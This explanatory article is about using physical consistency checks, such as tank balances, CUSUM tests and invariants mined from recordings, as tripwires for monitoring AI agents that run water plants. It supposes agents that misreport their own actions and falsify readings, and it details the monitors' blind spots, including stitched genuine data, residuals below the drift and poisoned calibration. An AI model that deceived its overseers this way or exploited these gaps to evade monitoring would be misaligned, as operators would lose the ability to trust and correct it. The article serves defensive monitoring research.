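# Physical, temporal and accounting checks as tripwires for AI agents

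## What a physical consistency check is and why one might watch an AI agent

A physical consistency check compares a report about a plant or machine with measurements that must agree with it if it is true. Engineers have long used such checks to find leaks and faulty meters, and security researchers later used them to detect intruders in industrial plants. People could use the same checks to monitor an AI system that operates equipment and reports on its own actions.

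Suppose an AI system at a water works controls a pump between two tanks. The system reports that it has switched the pump off, but the level in the downstream tank keeps rising as fast as before. Water has to come from somewhere, so either the pump is still running, water is entering by another route, or the level gauge is wrong. An operator can work that out without knowing anything about the AI system.

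The AI system here is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions in the world through software, machines or money, and reports on them. Its report conflicts with an invariant, a relation between measured quantities that holds whenever a system works normally. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, define the term for industrial plants as a condition among physical or chemical properties that must hold whenever the plant is in a given state. Some of their invariants apply only in a particular state: while an inlet valve is open, the flow meter on that inlet must show a flow. Others apply at all times, and the usual example is the balance of a tank:

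level at the next reading = level now + α × (inflow − outflow)

α converts a flow into a change of level and depends on the tank's dimensions. If a tank with a floor of 1.5 square metres takes in 2 cubic metres an hour and lets nothing out, its level rises by about 22 millimetres a minute. With the pump off and no other inlet, the level should not rise.

The monitor is the program or person that compares measurements with invariants and raises the alarm. In the water works, it could be a few lines of code that read the level gauge every five seconds. The comparison becomes a tripwire once somebody sets it up so that a failed check triggers an alarm, an investigation or a stop. The gauge provides an independent measurement, meaning one that the monitored agent can neither alter nor choose, as long as its signal reaches the monitor without passing through the agent's software.

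A recorded example comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. In one experiment, they switched off the pump that feeds the third stage, and a standby pump kept the water moving. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) replayed the recording against the rule that a stopped pump passes no flow, and the flow meter's readings broke the rule. An agent that reported "this pump is off" at that moment would have told the truth, but the alarm would still have been justified because something in the plant was wrong.

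### Three causes of the same alarm

A check often fails although nobody has lied. The agent may have sent the "off" command and reported success without confirming that the pump stopped, or it may rely on a model of the plant that no longer fits. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, lists drifting process models among the significant risks of bringing AI into operational technology. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical processes. The plant's own staff can also break an invariant. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the dataset notes of the research centre behind the plant, describes a harmless example. One recording began while the plant was emptying its storage tanks for maintenance,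 so for half an hour the level in the first tank changed although the data showed no water flowing in or out. A monitor applying the tank balance would have raised an alarm. iTrust later issued a second version without those thirty minutes.

A deceptive agent produces the same mismatch when it has the pump's true status in its logs but reports something else, perhaps because its instructions reward low electricity use. If it also makes the measurements show a good outcome that did not occur, that is measurement tampering.

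An outsider may also have taken over the agent or a sensor it relies on. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that raised the reported level of a SWaT tank above its real level. The controller treated the tank as too full and pumped water out, and the real level fell below its low mark. The controller was working as designed but on false data, and an agent in its place would have filed false reports without trying to deceive anyone.

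A careless agent, a deceptive one and a hijacked one can all produce the same readings, such as a pump that is off while the tank level rises. The monitor receives only these numbers, so a tank balance can reveal any of the three agents but can't be used to tell which one an operator has. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025), a review of more than 200 studies of anomaly detection, finds that telling attacks from faults is often impractical during real-time monitoring. Abshari and Sridhar argue that timely detection matters more than the category to the people running a plant, and cite the 2003 North American blackout, which was caused by software faults and operator error and affected about 50 million people.

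This is surely right for deciding whether to stop a pump, but it is less convincing for deciding whether to keep trusting an AI agent. A drifting gauge should be recalibrated, a deceptive agent should be withdrawn and its other reports doubted, and a hijacked agent should prompt a search of the network. To choose the right response, an investigator needs evidence from outside the check, such as command logs, network records or an in-person inspection of the pump. Many operators lack this evidence. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that, after an incident, too many organisations cannot determine what happened in their industrial systems, when it happened or why. Lee heads Dragos, which sells industrial monitoring, and so has an interest in saying this.

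### Why a false report is hard to keep consistent

The main argument for these checks is that physical quantities are linked. To hide a running pump, an agent has to report that the pump is off, make the flow meter on the pipe read zero, and make the level readings show that the upstream tank has stopped falling and the downstream tank has stopped rising, all at the right moment and by the right amount. Each additional meter adds another reading that the agent must falsify correctly.

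Nijsse and colleagues tested a version of this. They were concerned with plants that jointly train an intrusion detector and might contribute invented data to it, but they too asked whether a program can tell real readings from invented ones by physics alone. They took recordings of normal operation from SWaT, from a second test plant for water distribution called WADI, and from a simulated city network called BATADAL, and falsified them. In one variant they shifted the states of pumps and valves in time relative to the flows, which leaves the statistics of each channel intact. Between 28% and 97% of the rows then broke at least one invariant. In another they multiplied the flows by 1.3 and left the tank levels unchanged, and between 27% and 99% of rows broke at least one. The check rejected none of the 25 genuine stretches of data, and in the worst of them only 0.51% of rows broke an invariant.

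The result supports the argument for careless fabrication, but not much beyond it. Scripts produced these falsifications without regard to the invariants, and no AI agent took part. When Nijsse and colleagues stitched together pieces of genuine recordings, fewer than 0.4% of rows broke a rule and the data passed, because each piece obeyed physics by itself. They also derived their invariants automatically from operating records, without the plant's design drawings. An agent that has run a plant for months has much the same records, so one should assume that it could learn the same relations.

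The other advantage is that the monitor works without interpreting the agent's reasoning. Some ways of overseeing an AI system depend on reading its written reasoning or interpreting its internal workings, and both become harder to trust if the system has reason to mislead. An engineer can verify the tank balance with a tape measure and a stopwatch. The balance is the same whichever model controls the pump, so an operator can keep the monitor after replacing the agent with a newer one.

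The monitor detects only harm that disturbs a measured relation, and much harm does not. On SWaT's recorded attacks, five of the invariants that Nijsse and colleagues derived caught 12 of 35, and nine invariants caught 20. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that an agent is behaving well, even in a plant with many meters.

### Four conditions

A physical consistency check offers little protection unless the quantities it compares are physically linked, at least one measurement is independent of the agent, the tolerance is tight enough to catch discrepancies that matter, and somebody acts on the alarm.

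Plants differ greatly in how closely their readings are physically linked. Water suits the method well because it hardly compresses and it collects in tanks, where a gauge can measure it. For contrast, Nijsse and colleagues also tried HAI, a test installation with a boiler and a steam turbine. Their program found only three weak balances there, and no link between the state of a pump or valve and a flow. There were so few rules to violate that every batch of data passed. An agent that writes maintenance summaries or answers customers' letters may leave no physical trace.

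An AI agent threatens the independence condition most directly, because an agent that runs a plant usually handles the plant's data as well. If it supplies every number, it can supply a set that balances. It can do this without altering any readings, by choosing which gauge to quote or when to read it so that the figures fit. SWaT's designers faced another form of this problem. Adepu and Mathur describe one detector, Water Defense, that sits inside the plant's controllers and checks the readings that reach them, and a separate one with direct access to the sensors. If an intruder alters a reading on its way to a controller, Water Defense receives the altered figure and can catch it only if the other readings expose it, while the separate detector still receives the original.

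The monitor also needs a tolerance, which is the largest error it treats as noise. Meters are imprecise and water sloshes, so predicted and measured levels never agree exactly. Nijsse and colleagues set each tolerance at 1.5 times the error that normal data exceeded only once in a thousand readings. A tolerance that looks small can hide a lot of water. Suppose the monitor of the tank described above allows an error of 1 millimetre in each five-second reading. That is 1.5 litres every five seconds, or 18 litres a minute, nearly the entire output of SWaT. A smaller tolerance hides less but produces more false alarms, although a test that adds up small errors over time can partly avoid this trade-off.

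An alarm prevents damage only if someone or something acts on it in time. When a false level reading led a pump to draw on an almost empty tank, Adepu and Mathur observed that the flow stopped after about ten seconds and the pump grew noisy. It would eventually have overheated, though they note that a mechanical cut-off would prevent the damage. Their article covers two competitions in which visiting teams attacked SWaT and the defending teams could only raise alarms, so its results concern detection and don't show how much damage a response would have prevented.

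### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "tripwire" for diagnostic tests, possibly hidden from the AI system being tested, that shut the system down if they detect signs of dangerous activity. He classed tripwires as a way to limit what a system can do, and thought them more promising during development than against a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any device humans build. His definition doesn't specify what the tests measure, so a tripwire could monitor a water level as well as attempts to reach the internet.

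Industry arrived at the same check for practical reasons. Operators of pipelines and refineries compare what enters with what leaves, because a persistent difference means a leak, a theft or a bad meter. Extending the check from faults to intruders required little new physics. *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* describes an early experiment at SWaT in which researchers derived a single invariant from one part of the plant, coded it into that part's controller, and launched three types of stealthy attack meant to overflow a tank or cut production. Invariants are now one of several families of methods. Abshari and Sridhar class them as model-driven, alongside data-driven methods, in which a program learns normal behaviour from recordings, and hybrids of the two.

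Unlike an intruder, who starts outside and has to learn quickly how the plant works, an AI agent has legitimate access from the first day and all the time it needs to learn.

### The SWaT plant

Much of what researchers know about invariants comes from one installation, SWaT, which belongs to the Singapore University of Technology and Design and produces about 19 litres of treated water a minute. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) calls SWaT one of the most widely used benchmarks in research on the security of industrial control systems, which are the sensors, controllers and actuators (pumps, valves, motors) that run a physical process.

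The water passes through six stages. It enters a raw-water tank, receives chemical doses, goes through ultrafiltration membranes, and then passes ultraviolet lamps that destroy the remaining chlorine. A reverse-osmosis unit then removes inorganic impurities, and the last stage stores the product and keeps water for washing the membranes. Each stage has its own controller, but the stages depend on one another in ways that matter for invariants. For example, the level in the third stage's tank determines when the first stage's pump runs, so a false reading in one stage affects another. Goh and colleagues list 51 sensors and actuators, while Adepu and Mathur give 42 for the same plant.

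The recording that most studies use dates from December 2015. Goh and colleagues emptied the tanks, started the plant and ran it continuously for 11 days, logging every device once a second. The tanks took five to six hours to fill and settle. The researchers ran the plant without attacks for seven days, then launched 36 attacks over the remaining four, mostly lasting from a few minutes to an hour. Of these, 26 targeted a single device in a single stage, and 6 spanned more than one stage. The researchers logged each attack as they made it, so anyone testing a detector on the data knows when it should have raised an alarm.

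iTrust counts 41 attacks, while Nijsse and colleagues, who group adjoining stretches of attack data, count 35, so percentages from different studies are based on slightly different totals. A more serious limitation is that the research team chose the attacks using its own model of what an attacker might want. The SWaT results show how well invariants catch those chosen attacks on one small plant. None of the 36 attacks involved an AI agent misreporting its own work.

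### AI agents at the controls

AI agents can already operate industrial equipment, with or without permission. In October 2026 the US consultancy Booz Allen published a series of tests conducted in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives the same figure. These results concern intrusion and leave open whether an invariant would have caught the movement of the equipment, but they do indicate how fast a tripwire would have to be. A balance calculated once a day would be far too slow to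 catch an intruder at that speed.

Companies are also handing over control deliberately. Lee reports that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Xia's University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), shows how this can work. A language model receives a task in ordinary words, plans the steps and issues commands to production equipment through a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment that also supplies the agent with sensor readings. In Xia's prototypes, the commands were largely correct and the agents took over a substantial part of the manual work, though people still had to step in under safety-critical conditions.

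Xia lists dependence on precise digital representations as a limitation. An agent that perceives a plant only through its digital twin will report whatever the twin contains. If the twin no longer matches the pumps, even an honest agent will report a pump as off while the tank fills. A monitor that took its readings from the same twin would repeat the error, so it needs at least one gauge whose readings don't pass through the twin.

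## Turning a conservation law into an alarm

A gauge that bypasses the agent's software gives the monitor a reading it can trust, but the monitor still needs an expected value to compare it with and a rule for how big a difference matters. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues describe the standard arrangement in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. The monitor receives sensor measurements and the commands sent to pumps and valves, and uses them in a model of the plant to predict the next measurement. When that measurement arrives, the monitor subtracts the prediction from it to get the residual. A statistical test then determines whether the residual is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to justify an alarm.

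When an AI agent is at the controls, it matters which commands go into the model. Suppose the agent leaves a pump running and reports that it switched the pump off. If the monitor reads the commands from the wire to the pump, the model will correctly predict that the tank fills, the prediction will match the gauge, and the residual will be zero. The monitor can detect the lie only if it feeds the agent's report into the model, which then predicts a steady level while the gauge shows a rising one. Reading the wire lets the monitor check whether the equipment carried out its commands, which is what an engineer looking for a jammed valve wants to know. An operator who worries about both problems needs both comparisons.

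### Predicting the next reading

For a tank with vertical walls, conservation of mass gives

area × dh/dt = inflow − outflow

Here area is the tank's floor area in square metres, h is the water level in metres, dh/dt is the rate at which the level changes, and the flows are in cubic metres per second. The flows can come from meters. If a pump runs at only one speed, its flow can also be inferred from whether it is on, since it passes a known flow when on and none when off.

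A monitor takes readings at intervals, so it uses the stepwise tank balance given earlier, with α written out as Δt / area:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (Δt / area) × (inflow(k) − outflow(k))

Here k numbers the readings and Δt is the time between them. Urbina and colleagues used one-second steps, and Nijsse and colleagues used five-second steps. The step has to be short enough that the flows stay roughly constant within it. If a pump starts and stops between two hourly readings, the equation does not include the water it moved.

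Most plants have more than one tank, and engineers then use a general form known as the linear state-space model:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + ε(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k) + e(k)

The first line describes how the plant changes from one reading to the next, and the second describes what the sensors show. The single tank is the simplest case.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the single tank |
|---|---|---|
| x(k) | the state, meaning the numbers that describe the plant's condition at reading k | the water level |
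| u(k) | the inputs, meaning commands or known flows | inflow and outflow |
| y(k) | the sensor readings | the gauge's reading |
| A | how the present state carries over into the next | 1, because the water stays in the tank |
| B | how much each input changes the state | Δt/area for the inflow, −Δt/area for the outflow |
| C | how the readings depend on the state | 1, because the gauge shows the level |
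| D | any immediate effect of an input on a reading | 0 |
| ε(k) | random disturbances of the process, zero on average | small irregularities in the flow |
| e(k) | random errors of the sensors, zero on average | noise in the gauge |

With several tanks, x, u and y become lists of numbers and A, B and C become matrices. A pump that moves water from one tank to the next has two entries in B, a negative one for the tank it empties and a positive one for the tank it fills. A false report about the pump therefore has to be matched by false readings for both tanks.

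The monitor estimates the present state from the latest readings and inputs, moves that estimate forward one step, and converts the result into an expected reading. With hats marking estimates, the last two steps are x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) and ŷ(k+1) = C x̂(k+1). The random terms drop out because their average is zero. The residual is the actual reading minus the expected one, r(k+1) = y(k+1) − ŷ(k+1). For one tank with one gauge, the simplest estimate of the present level is the last reading.

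Engineers can work out the matrices for a water tank from little more than its dimensions. For most industrial processes, developing a model from fundamental physics is difficult and the expense is often hard to justify, as Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues point out in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*. Engineers more commonly use software from control vendors to fit a linear model to recordings of the plant's inputs and outputs. Programs such as the one Nijsse and colleagues wrote can also search these recordings for simpler rules.

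### Judging one residual or many

A stateless test checks each residual separately and raises the alarm if its size, |r(k)|, exceeds a fixed tolerance. This is enough to catch crude false readings. In one of SWaT's recorded attacks, the researchers lowered the reported level of the third-stage tank by 1 millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling, and the readings violated Nijsse and colleagues' tank balance.

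Smaller discrepancies call for a stateful test, which accumulates residuals over time. The one that control engineers use most in this field is the CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with every reading:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − d)

The constant d is the drift, an allowance for noise that the test subtracts each time. The total S grows while the residuals are larger than d and shrinks while they are smaller, but the "max" stops it from going below zero. The monitor raises the alarm when S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero.

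For example, the water level in a tank with a floor of 2 square metres and a net inflow of 0.001 cubic metres a second should rise by 30 millimetres a minute, but the reported level rises by only 20. If the monitor compares the predicted and reported levels once a minute, starting each prediction from the last reported level, each residual is 10 millimetres in size. A stateless test with a tolerance of 15 millimetres never raises an alarm, and after an hour 1,200 litres of water have gone unreported. A CUSUM test with d = 4 millimetres and a threshold of 30 millimetres adds 6 millimetres to its total each minute.

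| Minute | Expected rise since the start (mm) | Reported rise since the start (mm) | Size of the minute's residual (mm) | CUSUM total S (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 120 | 80 | 10 | 24 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 180 | 120 | 10 | 36 |

In the fifth minute the total equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the alarm comes in the sixth. By then the report is short by 60 millimetres, or 120 litres.

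CUSUM keeps small flow-meter errors from building up by subtracting d from the running total at every step. The monitor could instead do without the total, letting its prediction run on from the first reading and comparing levels rather than changes. The gap would then reach 20 millimetres in the second minute and trip even the stateless test, but meter errors would accumulate too. If the metered net inflow were wrong by 1%, the prediction would drift by 0.3 millimetres a minute, and the alarm would go off in less than an hour even if the level readings were correct. With CUSUM, a splash that produces a single residual of 12 millimetres raises the total to 8, and if the following residuals are about 1 millimetre, the total is back at zero three minutes later.

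The value of d determines which steady residuals can accumulate, and the threshold determines how long those take to trigger the alarm. For a steady residual of size R, the alarm comes at the first reading n for which n × (R − d) exceeds the threshold. With the figures above, a residual of 40 millimetres triggers the alarm in the first minute and one of 5 millimetres in the thirty-first. A steady residual of 4 millimetres a minute, which is 8 litres a minute in this tank, never triggers it, and neither does any smaller one.

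At each step, the original form of CUSUM adds the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the reading under attack divided by its probability in normal operation. This requires knowing how an attacker's readings are distributed. Cárdenas and colleagues object that an adversary can choose any sequence of readings, so assuming a distribution in advance limits what the test can detect. They instead use |r| − d, which only needs to be negative on average when the plant is normal and positive on average when somebody interferes. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, since nobody has a reliable statistical description of how one would falsify a level reading.

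A trial at SWaT resembled the case of an agent that lies about a pump. Urbina and colleagues made an acid-dosing pump ignore "off" commands while reporting its status as "off", and only the stateful test raised an alarm.

### Why an honest tank fails to balance

Even honest reports leave a residual, most obviously because sensors are imprecise. Junejo and Yau, in *Data Driven Physical Modelling for Intrusion Detection*, found that noise in SWaT's sensors sometimes makes them register flow through a closed valve. Code that checks for "no flow" therefore has to compare the meter reading with a small positive number instead of zero.

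Noise matters more when the time step is short. In the worked example, the tank's level rises 30 millimetres in a minute but only 2.5 millimetres in five seconds, so over the shorter step, ripples of a millimetre or two are nearly as large as the change the monitor has to measure. A longer step makes the change easier to distinguish from the noise but delays the alarm.

Drift, the slow shift of a sensor away from its true value (unrelated to the constant d, which is also called drift), affects the balance differently depending on the instrument. A level gauge that always reads 20 millimetres too high does no harm, because the balance uses only changes in level and the error cancels. A flow meter that always reads too high adds the same error at every step, and CUSUM accumulates these errors. Some instruments drift too far to be used this way. The baselines of SWaT's chemical analysers shifted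 by up to 18 standard deviations between recordings, and Nijsse and colleagues left those channels out when they trained their detector.

Water also leaves by unmetered routes. A leak of 2 litres a minute reduces the rise in the example tank by 1 millimetre a minute. Nijsse and colleagues add a constant to each tank balance and fit it to normal data, so that it absorbs steady unmetered losses and any constant sensor bias.

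Switching a pump or valve causes larger but brief errors. A pump takes time to reach its full flow, and the flow through a valve changes while the valve moves. In the acid-dosing stage that Urbina and colleagues modelled, the acidity did not begin to respond until 35 time steps after the pump started and 20 after it stopped. For the rules that link a pump or valve to a flow, Nijsse and colleagues exclude readings taken during a switch. This prevents legitimate switching from raising alarms but leaves those moments unchecked.

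The model may be wrong. If the tank's floor measures 1.9 square metres but the code uses 2, the level rises by 31.6 millimetres a minute instead of the predicted 30. The error grows with the flow and vanishes when the pumps stop, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it. Fitted linear models can also become inaccurate when operating conditions change. Cárdenas and colleagues derived theirs by approximating a simulated chemical reactor around its steady operating point, and they describe it as a good representation when conditions stay reasonably close to that point. An AI agent told to make a plant more efficient might well move it away from those conditions. The residuals would then grow even if the agent had reported everything correctly, and engineers would have to refit the model before they could rely on the alarms again.

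### Setting the tolerance from normal operation

Engineers can't calculate all these errors in advance, so they run the plant normally, collect the residuals, and choose a tolerance that those residuals rarely exceed.

Nijsse and colleagues set aside 30% of SWaT's normal recording for this, fitted their equations on half of that portion and measured the residuals on the other half. A model fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data, so a tolerance taken from the same data would be too tight. They set each tolerance 50% above the error that one reading in a thousand exceeds. Without that margin, a monitor taking a reading every five seconds would raise about 17 false alarms a day for each invariant. The half used for tolerances covers about twenty hours, or some 14,000 readings, so the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on the fourteen or so largest residuals and can't reflect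 anything that happens once a month.

CUSUM needs two settings, and Cárdenas and colleagues show how to choose each. They ran ten thousand 40-hour simulations of the reactor without attacks and computed the average size of the residual for each of three sensors. They set d just above each sensor's average, choosing 0.065 for one whose average was 0.0642. A smaller d would let the total climb during normal operation until it raised a false alarm.

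To choose the threshold, they ran twenty more simulations without attacks and counted the false alarms at different values. As the threshold rose, the number of false alarms fell exponentially while the time needed to detect an attack grew only linearly, so a high threshold suits a slow process. For the sensor just mentioned, a threshold of 7 gave only one false alarm, but they chose 50. With thresholds this high, the test still detected the attacks within a couple of hours, and the reactor needs at least ten hours to reach an unsafe pressure. The same settings would be too slow for the SWaT pump that ran out of water in about ten seconds.

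Cárdenas and colleagues then simulated another thousand 40-hour runs without an attack, more than four years of operation, and the test raised no false alarms. A real plant is unlikely to match this, because the simulator's noise follows the same pattern in every run, whereas real pumps wear, membranes clog and staff open valves by hand. Real plants also seldom provide so much attack-free data. Urbina and colleagues, for example, calibrated their water-level test on eight hours of it.

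All of these procedures assume that the calibration recording contains no falsified readings. Researchers can easily ensure this on a test plant because they decide when the attacks begin. It is harder for an operator who installs a monitor after an AI agent has been running the plant for months. If the agent has been under-reporting a flow by 5 litres a minute all along, the fitted constant will include the discrepancy as though it were a leak, and the tolerance will be centred on the false figure. A recording from before the agent took over avoids this, but the agent may now run the plant quite differently. None of the calibrations described here involved an AI agent, so we don't know how serious the problem would be in practice.

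### Invariants inside a working controller

In May 2016 Adepu and Mathur published the single-invariant experiment mentioned earlier, *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*. They launched attacks while the plant was in different states. They also studied the effect of a power failure, which an attacker might cause, and how well detection worked under several design parameters. They concluded that although the experiment looked simple, the results pointed to challenges in implementing the method in an operational plant.

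A companion experiment from the same month shows those challenges in more detail. *Distributed Detection of Single-Stage Multipoint Cyber Attacks in a Water Treatment Plant* (Adepu and Mathur, 2016) proposed a method for detecting attacks that falsify two or more devices in one stage. The patent *Method of detecting cyber attacks on a cyber physical system* (2021) describes the method and its settings. The checks run inside the controllers of SWaT's first four stages. In each cycle, a controller reads the sensors, computes its commands and applies them, and the added code compares the readings with the invariants.

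One of these invariants is the tank balance. The researchers ran SWaT several times without attacks to find the mean and standard deviation of the gap between the estimated and measured levels. The controller averages this gap over ten readings and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.55 in the gauge's units. This test is also stateful, but it covers only ten readings, whereas a CUSUM total can build up over hours.

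The patent warns that the number of readings needs careful choice because it affects detection. Suppose the average slides forward with each reading and the gap has been close to zero. If the controller averages ten readings, a single faulty one has to be off by more than 5.5 to cause a false alarm, and a steady error of 1.1 triggers the alarm at the sixth reading. If it averages a hundred, the faulty reading has to be off by more than 55, but the steady error doesn't trigger the alarm until the fifty-first reading. Neither setting detects a steady error below 0.55.

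The controllers also check rules that apply only in a given state, which can catch harmful commands that the tank balance misses. If an agent orders a pump to keep filling a full tank and the pump does so, the level rises as the model predicts and the residual is zero. One of the state rules requires the first-stage pump to be off whenever the third-stage tank is high, so it would flag the order. Engineers have to derive such rules from the plant's design, because conservation of mass holds whether a command is sensible or harmful.

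The patent reports that the two types of invariant together detected every attack in the main experiment, almost immediately after launch. This was largely because the stages exchange readings. An attacker who controls all the first-stage devices can make their readings consistent, but the third-stage controller has its own level gauge. If the first-stage pump stops while the third-stage tank is low, the third-stage controller detects a broken rule regardless of what the first-stage controller receives. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the same connection between stages, with a mathematical model and CUSUM, to detect attacks downstream of where they occurred.

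The perfect score calls for some caution because it comes from a chosen set of attacks. The researchers drew up 36 attacks on the first stage and 104 on the third, but the patent states that they launched only a limited selection. They left out attacks during transient states, such as the moments after a pump starts, because these took longer to set up. According to the patent, earlier work had found such attacks difficult to detect, and they occur when a tank balance is least reliable. The result therefore covers a plant in steady operation. None of the invariants can reveal an intruder who only reads the sensors, since this moves no water.

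The researchers then looked for an attack that their checks would miss and found one. They falsified the first tank's level readings to stay consistent with the flow into it, and the tank overflowed without an alarm. Because the tank is in the first stage, there were no readings from an earlier stage to contradict the false ones. The researchers proposed adding an invariant that a full tank with a closed inlet valve must still be full at the next reading. This would detect this particular attack, but they wrote it after seeing the tank overflow.

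## Where the rules come from and how many attacks they catch

Operators can work out these rules from the plant's design, mine them from recordings of normal operation, or have a language model write or interpret them. They can also train a statistical model on the recordings instead of writing rules. The choice of method affects how many harmful events the monitor can catch, but the plant's instruments matter at least as much.

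### Rules from the plant's design

Engineers can derive invariants from design documents by asking which devices depend on which. Yoong, Palleti and colleagues (2021) did this systematically in *Deriving invariant checkers for critical infrastructure using axiomatic design principles*. In axiomatic design, a designer lists the functions a system must perform, assigns components to each, and marks in a matrix which functions and components affect one another. Yoong and colleagues listed eight broad functions for SWaT, such as tracking the flow of water, and split them into 30 specific ones. This gave them small groups of dependent devices, such as the first tank's inlet valve and level gauge.

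For each group, an engineer lists the possible combinations of states and marks each as normal or anomalous. The valve and the gauge have four combinations, and "valve open, tank high" is anomalous because the tank could overflow. Each added device doubles the number of combinations, so a group of two pumps, a valve and a gauge has 16. If the engineer can't fill in the whole table, a decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions from labelled examples, can label the rest. Yoong and colleagues trained one on 13 of the 16 combinations, and it labelled all 16 correctly.

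They ended up with a total of eight invariants for SWaT and the WADI distribution network. These raised no false alarms on 21 days of normal recordings, excluding moments when a valve or pump was switching, and caught all 13 attacks in the trial. However, the attacks targeted devices that the invariants cover, so the result indicates that the checks work where they apply but doesn't measure how often an attack would fall outside them.

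A built plant differs slightly from its design, so rules taken from design documents can raise false alarms. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from WADI. According to the design, a certain valve is off whenever the level in a tank is below 60. That rule produced 55 false alarms in the paper's test, while the same rule with a limit of 59.04, taken from the plant's recordings, produced none.

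Engineers also tend to write rules for devices in the same stage or neighbouring ones, so they miss relations between devices in more distant stages. Rules that sort a gauge's readings into "high" and "low" can't detect a false reading that stays in the same band as the true one. Yoong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend running their checks alongside methods that predict the reading itself.

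The controllers' program is also a kind of design document, and a more exact one. Rules that ignore what the plant is doing at the time can be too loose. If a pipe carries 2.5 cubic metres an hour with its pump on and nothing with its pump off, a single range has to accept anything from 0 to 2.5 whether the pump is on or off. *SAIN* addresses this by identifying the states in the controllers' program and the transitions between them, and deriving tighter limits for each state.

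### Rules mined from recordings

Feng and colleagues' own method needs no design documents. It takes a log of every sensor and actuator, recorded once a second while the plant runs normally, and produces a list of rules that hold throughout the log.

Their program first turns the log into statements that are true or false at each second. For a pump, these are "on" and "off". A sensor reading can take any value, so the program creates statements about it in two ways. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the changes from one second to the next, which sorts them into a few typical groups (a tank might have one for filling, one for draining and one for standing still). It also works out which reading triggered each switch of a pump or valve, which yields statements such as "the level is below 59.04". The program created 195 statements from SWaT's log.

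The program then searches for rules of the form X ⇒ Y, meaning that whenever the statements in X are true, those in Y are true as well. Let σ(X) be the share of seconds in which everything in X holds. A rule qualifies only if

σ(X and Y) / σ(X) = 1

A single exception anywhere in the log therefore disqualifies it. To exclude coincidences, the program also requires the rule to apply often enough:

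σ(X and Y) > max(γ × σ(rarest statement in the rule), θ)

Both γ and θ are settings between 0 and 1. If a pump is on 20% of the time and γ is 0.9, a rule about the pump being on must apply in more than 18% of all seconds. θ sets a minimum share of seconds for every rule, however rare its statements. Feng and colleagues chose both settings by trying combinations on a second recording of normal operation and keeping the combination that gave the most rules without exceeding a set limit on false alarms.

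One of the rules mined from WADI reads:

1_P_002 = OFF ⇒ 1_P_004 = OFF, 1_P_006 = OFF

One rule for WADI is that whenever the second pump of the first stage is off, the fourth and sixth are off too. In one recorded attack, researchers manipulated pumps to try to burst a pipe. The readings broke this rule for about 95% of the attack, and the rule caused no false alarms. None of the 22 rules that Feng and colleagues had derived from WADI's design could detect the attack.

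The rule is useful, but nothing in physics stops the fourth pump from running while the second is off. The mining program found a pattern in how WADI's controllers run the pumps, and it can't distinguish such patterns from physical relations because both hold in every second of the log. If an AI agent took over the plant and was told to save electricity, it might run the pumps in a new order and break many mined rules, even though its reports were truthful and the tank balance still held.

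Engineers had written 38 rules for SWaT. Mining produced 5,805 with a limit of one false alarm per ten thousand normal readings, and 17,737 with a limit of one per thousand. About 65% of the mined rules connect stages that aren't neighbours, where people tend not to look for rules.

Mining works poorly for operations that the log seldom contains. Under the stricter limit, the best value of θ for SWaT was 0.32, so no rule could include a statement that was true less than about a third of the time. The resulting rules don't cover what should happen while a rarely used valve is open. Normal operations missing from the log may break rules when they first occur, and Feng and colleagues warn that a log covering only part of a plant's normal range can lead to many false alarms. Zhu, Ding and colleagues, in *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems*, extended rule mining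 to dependencies over time, which matter when an effect follows its cause after a delay.

### Models trained on normal operation

A trained model gives up readable rules altogether. It learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm when new data looks different.

PASAD, which Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren published in 2018, does this with the history of a single sensor. It cuts the normal readings into overlapping stretches of equal length and uses linear algebra to find the few basic shapes that make up most of them. During operation it compares the latest stretch x with the average normal stretch c, counting only differences along those shapes:

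D = ‖Uᵀ(x − c)‖²

The columns of U are the basic shapes, and PASAD raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. It needs no model of the plant and little work from engineers. But because it analyzes each sensor separately, it doesn't check whether a level agrees with the flows around it. A legitimate new way of running the plant can also look like an attack.

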